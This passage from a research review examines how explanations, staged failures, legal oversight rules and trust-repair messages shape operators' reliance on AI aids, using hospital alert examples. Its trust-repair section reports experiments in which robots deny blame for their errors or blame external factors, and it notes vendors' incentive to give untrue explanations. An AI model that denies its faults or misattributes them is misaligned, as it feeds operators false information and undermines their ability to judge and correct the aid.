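An explanation could help an operator catch an error they would miss if they saw only the AI's answer. Bansal, Wu and colleagues tested this in studies with 1,626 people, reported in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020). Online workers judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test, with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation: highlighted words for the reviews, or a short written argument for the logic questions.

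Seeing the AI's answers and confidence, without explanations, was enough for people to outperform both the AI and people working alone. On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, the AI scored 84%, and people who saw its answers and confidence scored 89%. People who also saw the main type of explanation scored 88%, which was not significantly different. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explanations improved accuracy when the AI was right and reduced it when the AI was wrong.

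The book reviews were an exception. When the AI misjudged one, people who saw explanations did about 5% better than those who saw only the AI's confidence. People working alone correctly judged most of the reviews the AI got wrong, so participants may have noticed its errors and learned to rely on it less.

Earlier studies had found that explanations improved decisions, but in those studies the AI was much more accurate than the people. In one that Bansal and colleagues cite, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people with the AI 75%. If their errors are independent, such an AI is right in about 86% of its disagreements with a person, so anything that makes people defer to it more often will improve results. An explanation can therefore help by being persuasive, even if it doesn't help anyone recognise a mistake. When the person and the AI are equally accurate,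 each is right in half of their disagreements, so deferring more often gains nothing.

How people used the explanations may be part of the problem. Among those who mentioned using the highlights in reviews, about 30% used them to read faster and 17% to check the AI's reasoning. Someone who reads only the highlighted praise can miss a complaint at the end of the review. For the logic questions, where checking an argument meant working through it, only 2% used the explanations to check the AI.

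Bansal and colleagues also tried adaptive explanations, which gave the case for a second answer when the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve, perhaps because doubting an answer is easier than finding the right one. When experts wrote the explanations, more people found the AI helpful, but they did not make better decisions.

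More recent findings are similar. In the 2026 experiment where the AI's answers raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, adding explanations did not improve it further (48.8%), although participants became more confident. The nursing participants at Ohio State also did no better when the software highlighted the data behind its predictions. *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defenses* reports that even the phrasing of an explanation can lead security analysts towards over-reliance or lasting scepticism.

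*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a critique of the field, argues that people take the presence of an explanation as a general sign of competence instead of examining its content. It cites an experiment in which, when the AI was wrong, people did best with the displays they least liked and trusted. It recommends making operators do something before they accept advice, such as stating why it might be wrong. This could work when decisions are few and important, but a nurse with 60 alerts an hour would not have time and would probably start typing the same answer every time.

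Explanations seem most promising when checking them is much quicker than solving the case unaided. For example, a clinician can easily compare "Heart rate 130 at 14:05" with the patient, but a paragraph of fluent reasoning takes effort to test and may persuade her before she finds any flaw.

### Practice with the aid's failures

Operators can also see the aid make mistakes before they depend on it. The best evidence that this helps is the space-capsule experiment by Manzey and colleagues, in which students who had seen one early wrong diagnosis checked later ones more thoroughly and were less likely to accept another wrong one. That error came at the start of the work, but a trainer could stage one beforehand.

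Practice does seem to teach people how good an aid is, but not how much to rely on it. After 80 practice trials with feedback, Wiczorek and Meyer's students gave the 90% aid an average trust rating of 3.4 and the 70% aid 2.5, but they still gave both aids the wrong weight. The students in the simulated chemical plant practised on 100 containers, with a sound after every wrong decision, and were then told the true PPVs. Even so, those with the yes-or-no alarm responded to 38 of its 68 alerts. Since 43% of the alerts were true and both kinds of error carried the same penalty, they would have made fewer mistakes by ignoring them all.

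Training should include what to do when the aid is likely to be wrong. Wiczorek and Meyer suggest teaching operators to recognise situations that are hard for the system but easy for them, or the reverse. On a ward, nurses could practise on cases where the software is likely to be wrong, such as a loose oxygen sensor or a patient with chronic lung disease, and learn to check the sensor or the patient's usual reading before acting. They could also practise on cases where the software detects a slow decline that most nurses miss.

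Too many staged failures could create distrust. In the running-count model with equal weights, a nurse who starts with trust of 0.90 (*a* = 9, *b* = 1) and sees ten failures in 20 practice cases ends with trust of 0.63, even if the aid is right 90% of the time in real use. Trainers would need to tell her that they chose the failures on purpose and that such failures are rare on the ward, and say how rare.

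### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will legally require some of this for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 13, the provider's instructions must state how accurate the system is and which known circumstances could affect its accuracy. Under Article 14, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop it.

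The mine-detection study suggests that stating an aid's error rate will not be enough to show operators when to trust it, since students who were told the rate trusted the aid more but were no better at finding mines. To interpret an alert correctly, a nurse also needs to know the share of alerts on her own ward that are correct (the positive predictive value, or PPV), which the hospital would have to measure.

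## Repairing trust after a failure

Even an operator who knows an aid's error rate can lose trust in the aid when it fails. Her trust may recover if the aid works well again, if it displays an apology or an explanation, or if its owner finds and corrects the fault.

### Recovery through good performance

*Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (Liu, Akash and colleagues, 2021) tracked people's trust before and after a failure. Online participants watched a recording of a simulated self-driving car at ten intersections. The car normally began slowing smoothly more than 60 metres before the stop line, but at some intersections it braked hard with less than 25 metres to go. Participants rated their trust after each intersection and could press the spacebar to show that they wanted to take over. The researchers analysed data from 138 of the 239 people who completed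 the study, leaving out those whose drives had no errors or had errors only at the end.

Trust rose gradually while the car braked well, fell sharply after it braked late, and then rose again more slowly than at the start. In one version of the drive, the car braked late at the sixth and tenth intersections, and trust fell much more after the first error than after the second. The three smooth stops in between were too few to show whether trust would have recovered fully. The slower recovery does not prove that people remained suspicious, because in the running-count model each success also counts for less as experience accumulates.

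Trust varied widely between people. A clustering method sorted 102 participants into a "confident" group and 36 into a "skeptical" one. The skeptical participants started with less trust, lost it faster and still had less during the recovery, even at intersections where they did not want to take over. The method used these same measures to form the groups, so the differences don't prove that there are two natural types of people. Modelling the groups separately reduced Liu and colleagues' error in predicting trust by about 30%, much more than splitting people by age, gender or driving style did. But they assigned people to groups using data from the whole drive, including the recovery. A real system would have to classify drivers before the recovery, so its predictions would probably improve less.

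If nurses vary in the same way, about a quarter of them could remain wary of an aid after the ward's average trust had mostly recovered.

### Apologies, denials, explanations and promises

Most research on repairing trust with words comes from experiments with robots. Esterwood and Robert (2022), in *Having the Right Attitude*, tested four strategies in a virtual warehouse. A robot fetched ten boxes, and the participant checked each box's serial number against the correct one before approving or rejecting it. The third, sixth and ninth boxes were wrong. The table shows the message that followed each error.

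| Strategy | What it does | Robot's message |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | Expresses regret | "I'm sorry I got the wrong box that time." |
| Denial | Rejects blame | "I picked the correct box that time so something else must have gone wrong." |
| Explanation | Gives a reason | "I see, that was the wrong serial number." |
| Promise | Commits to doing better | "I'll do better next time and get the right box." |

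Each message went to 20 people, and another 20 worked with a robot that gave no message. Without a message, each error lowered trust by about one point compared with a robot that made no errors, a large effect of between 1.4 and 1.8 standard deviations. The type of message made no significant difference after any of the errors. It accounted for about 9% of the variation in lost trust after the first error, 5% after the second and 2% after the third.

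With groups this small, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference, and the result after the first error came close to significance. Esterwood and Robert also counted any rise in trust as no change, so they could not have detected a message that left people more trusting than before.

Trust repair may work better on some people than others. After the second error, promises worked better for participants who liked the idea of working with robots. This did not happen after the first or third error, so it may be a chance result. *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025) found that people with a strong general tendency to trust were more receptive to apologies.

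In two studies in *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* (Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt, 2022), an apology combined with an explanation significantly helped trust to recover among civilians but not among military participants. The 64 civilians in one study and 65 military participants in the other watched videos of a house search, guided by a drone that reported whether there was danger ahead. Halfway through each search, the drone gave wrong advice, and half of the participants then heard it express regret and explain the error.

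A significant result in one group but not the other doesn't establish that the groups differ, especially with only about 32 people per condition. But it is a reason not to assume that trained operators will respond to an apology as laypeople do. In one of the two searches, Kox and colleagues also had the drone report how certain it was. This raised trust in both studies, and civilians lost less trust after the wrong advice if the drone had reported its certainty.

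Esterwood and Robert later combined 22 studies, with 3,763 participants, that compared trust repair strategies with no repair. Apologies and explanations worked best, but the overall effect was small (Hindi, 2025, *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*). Esterwood considers it too small to be useful in practice. A small effect is conventionally about a fifth of a standard deviation. At that size, about 58% of people who received a repair would trust the robot more than the average person who did not, compared with 50% if the repair had no effect.

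### When the aid fails again

Repair becomes harder when errors continue. The University of Michigan School of Information's *Robot* (2023) describes a study of 240 people in which none of the four strategies fully restored a robot's perceived trustworthiness after three mistakes. According to *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), apologies, explanations and promises had similar effects after repeated errors, while denials were the least effective. Esterwood takes such results to mean that robots need better repair strategies. But three mistakes give people good reason to trust a robot less, and a message that fully restored their trust would lead them to ignore its record.

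Promising that a failure won't happen again is a risky way to repair trust. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites a study in which trust fell more sharply after a robot broke a promise than after simpler repairs. If an uncorrected fault recurs on one night in five, the promise has a 67% chance of being broken within five nights.

Explanations may repair trust for longer than apologies do. In *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies*, Pak and Rovira (2023) treat trust repair as a form of persuasion. They predict that a detailed explanation will have a lasting effect on people who have the time and motivation to think about it, and that repetition will strengthen this effect. An apology gives people little to think about, so it can work even on someone who is busy, but Pak and Rovira expect its effect to fade quickly and weaken with repetition.

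These predictions come from research on persuasion in general. Pak and Rovira could compare them only roughly with earlier repair experiments, many of which measured trust only after the repair and at different intervals. If the predictions are right, a nurse would get more from an explanation at the end of a shift than from one during a resuscitation.

### What people do after a repair

Much of this evidence consists of trust ratings. In Esterwood and Robert's warehouse study, participants could check every serial number, so they never had to depend on the robot. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) instead examined whether people sent a delivery robot out alone or steered it themselves. Long explanations repaired trust best after a failure, while denials were best at preventing its loss. One long explanation was that a smudge on the robot's cameras had caused the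 failure and that a staff member had cleaned the lens.

The success of denials conflicts with the finding that they did worst after repeated errors. In *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* (2025), denials also worked, as did promises and justifications. A denial may be more convincing when people cannot easily see who or what was at fault, whereas in the warehouse they could see the wrong serial number. Even where denials work, they are a poor choice for an aid that made the error, because they give the operator false information.

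*When Robots Say No* (2025) also cites an experiment in which the timing of a repair changed how many people followed a robot out of a building in a simulated emergency. Trust ratings alone may not reveal such effects on behaviour. In the study of robot voices, people's behaviour in a game showed more trust in a modern synthetic voice than in the robot's default voice, but their questionnaire answers showed the opposite.

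### Restoring trust in an aid that is still faulty

The main objection to apologies is that they can restore trust without correcting the fault. Suppose an oxygen alarm still uses the wrong limit for patients with chronic lung disease. A nurse is right to distrust the alarm for those patients, and an apology that restores her trust makes that trust less well calibrated.

An accurate explanation could instead lead the nurse to distrust the software only for the patients on whom it is unreliable. Suppose the software assesses 100 patients, 20 of whom have chronic lung disease. It assesses 40% of those 20 correctly and 95% of the others, while the nurse assesses 80% of each group correctly. The table shows how many patients they would assess correctly after each response to an error.

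| Nurse's response to the error | Correct assessments |
|---|---|
| Stops using the software | 80 |
| Accepts an apology and follows the software for everyone | 84 |
| Learns the cause and assesses patients with lung disease herself | 92 |
| Receives a wrong explanation and assesses 20 other patients herself | 81 |

The apology does some good in this example because the software is more accurate than the nurse on average. If half of the patients had lung disease, following the software for every patient would produce only about 68 correct assessments, and she would do better to stop using it.

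The experiments show that explanations can raise trust, but offer little evidence that they confine distrust in this way. The warehouse robot's explanation only restated the error, so it gave people no idea which boxes were more likely to be wrong. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* (Han and Ko, 2025) reports an experiment with 294 people in which a single error accounted for about 14% of the variation in trust. Explanations afterwards helped trust recover, and there was some evidence that it rose above its original level. People may have learned something reassuring about how the adviser worked, but they may also have come to trust it too much, as Dzindolet's students did when an explanation raised their trust in a detector that did not deserve it.

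The explanation that best repairs trust may not be the true one. *When Robots Say No* cites a navigation experiment by Bai and Chen in which blaming external factors repaired trust best. A vendor that chose explanations to raise trust scores would therefore have a reason to blame a hospital's network for a failure, whatever the real cause.

In Bansal's game with the AI adviser Marvin, workers learned which advice to reject from feedback on many decisions rather than from a single message. To test directly whether a single message can teach this, researchers could explain one error accurately to operators, then compare how often they followed the aid in the affected cases and in the others.

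Correcting the error helps repair trust. In *REX* (2024), people trusted a robot more when it corrected its failure and explained what it had done than when it did nothing. Participants said even a partial correction helped. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the explanation, because the robot that did nothing also explained nothing.

### Withdrawing and relaunching an alert system

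When a hospital's aid fails, the people responsible for it have to find the fault, tell staff, correct it and decide when the aid is ready to be used again. Three earlier cases cover parts of this process: the pause in Michigan's sepsis alerts, the alarm corrections on cruise ships, and the removal of irrelevant alerts for hospital pharmacists. None of these accounts compares trust before and after the change, so they cannot show whether the change repaired it.

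To find the fault, a hospital needs to know what the false alerts have in common. A review may reveal a few patterns, as it did for the incorrect drug alerts. If nearly all the false oxygen alarms concern patients with lung disease, the alarm limit is more likely to be at fault than the sensors.

Once the hospital knows the cause of the fault, it should tell nurses, even if the fix is weeks away. It could ask them to compare each oxygen alarm with the patient's usual level, and tell them that other alarms are unaffected. Nurses can then allow for the fault and have no reason to distrust the rest of the system.

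Explaining a failure may restore less of nurses' trust if the failure resulted from a deliberate choice. In *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025), a human or robot partner led people into a hazard. The partner's explanation that it had failed to detect the threat repaired its perceived ability, benevolence and integrity, but the explanation that it had knowingly chosen a fast but risky route repaired only its perceived ability. Similarly, if a hospital sets a high threshold for sepsis alerts to reduce false alarms and the software then misses a patient with sepsis, explaining the threshold may convince nurses that the software worked as designed, but not that the hospital chose well.

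After the correction, the hospital can run the aid silently while someone checks whether each alert is true. Suppose 15% of alerts were true before the correction and 30% of the silent alerts are true. With 20 silent alerts, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 10% to 50%, so the aid might not have improved. With 100, the interval would be about 21% to 39%, which is much better evidence that the correction worked.

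Nurses will still remember the old alerts when the aid returns. Suppose a nurse has seen 100 alerts, 15 of them true, and then sees 20 from the corrected version, six of them true. If she counts them together, she will expect about 18% of future alerts to be true instead of the new version's 30%. Telling her what changed and how the aid performed in the silent trial gives her a reason to judge the new version separately. A new name or sound for the alert would make it easier to separate the two.

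To find out whether the relaunch repaired trust, the hospital would have to measure nurses' trust and their responses to true and false alerts before withdrawing the aid, then again some weeks after its return. Relaunching the aid ward by ward in random order would help separate the effect of the correction from other changes in the hospital. Trust should rise for the corrected alert but not for unchanged alerts. If it rose equally for both, the announcement would have made nurses more confident in the unchanged alerts without good reason.
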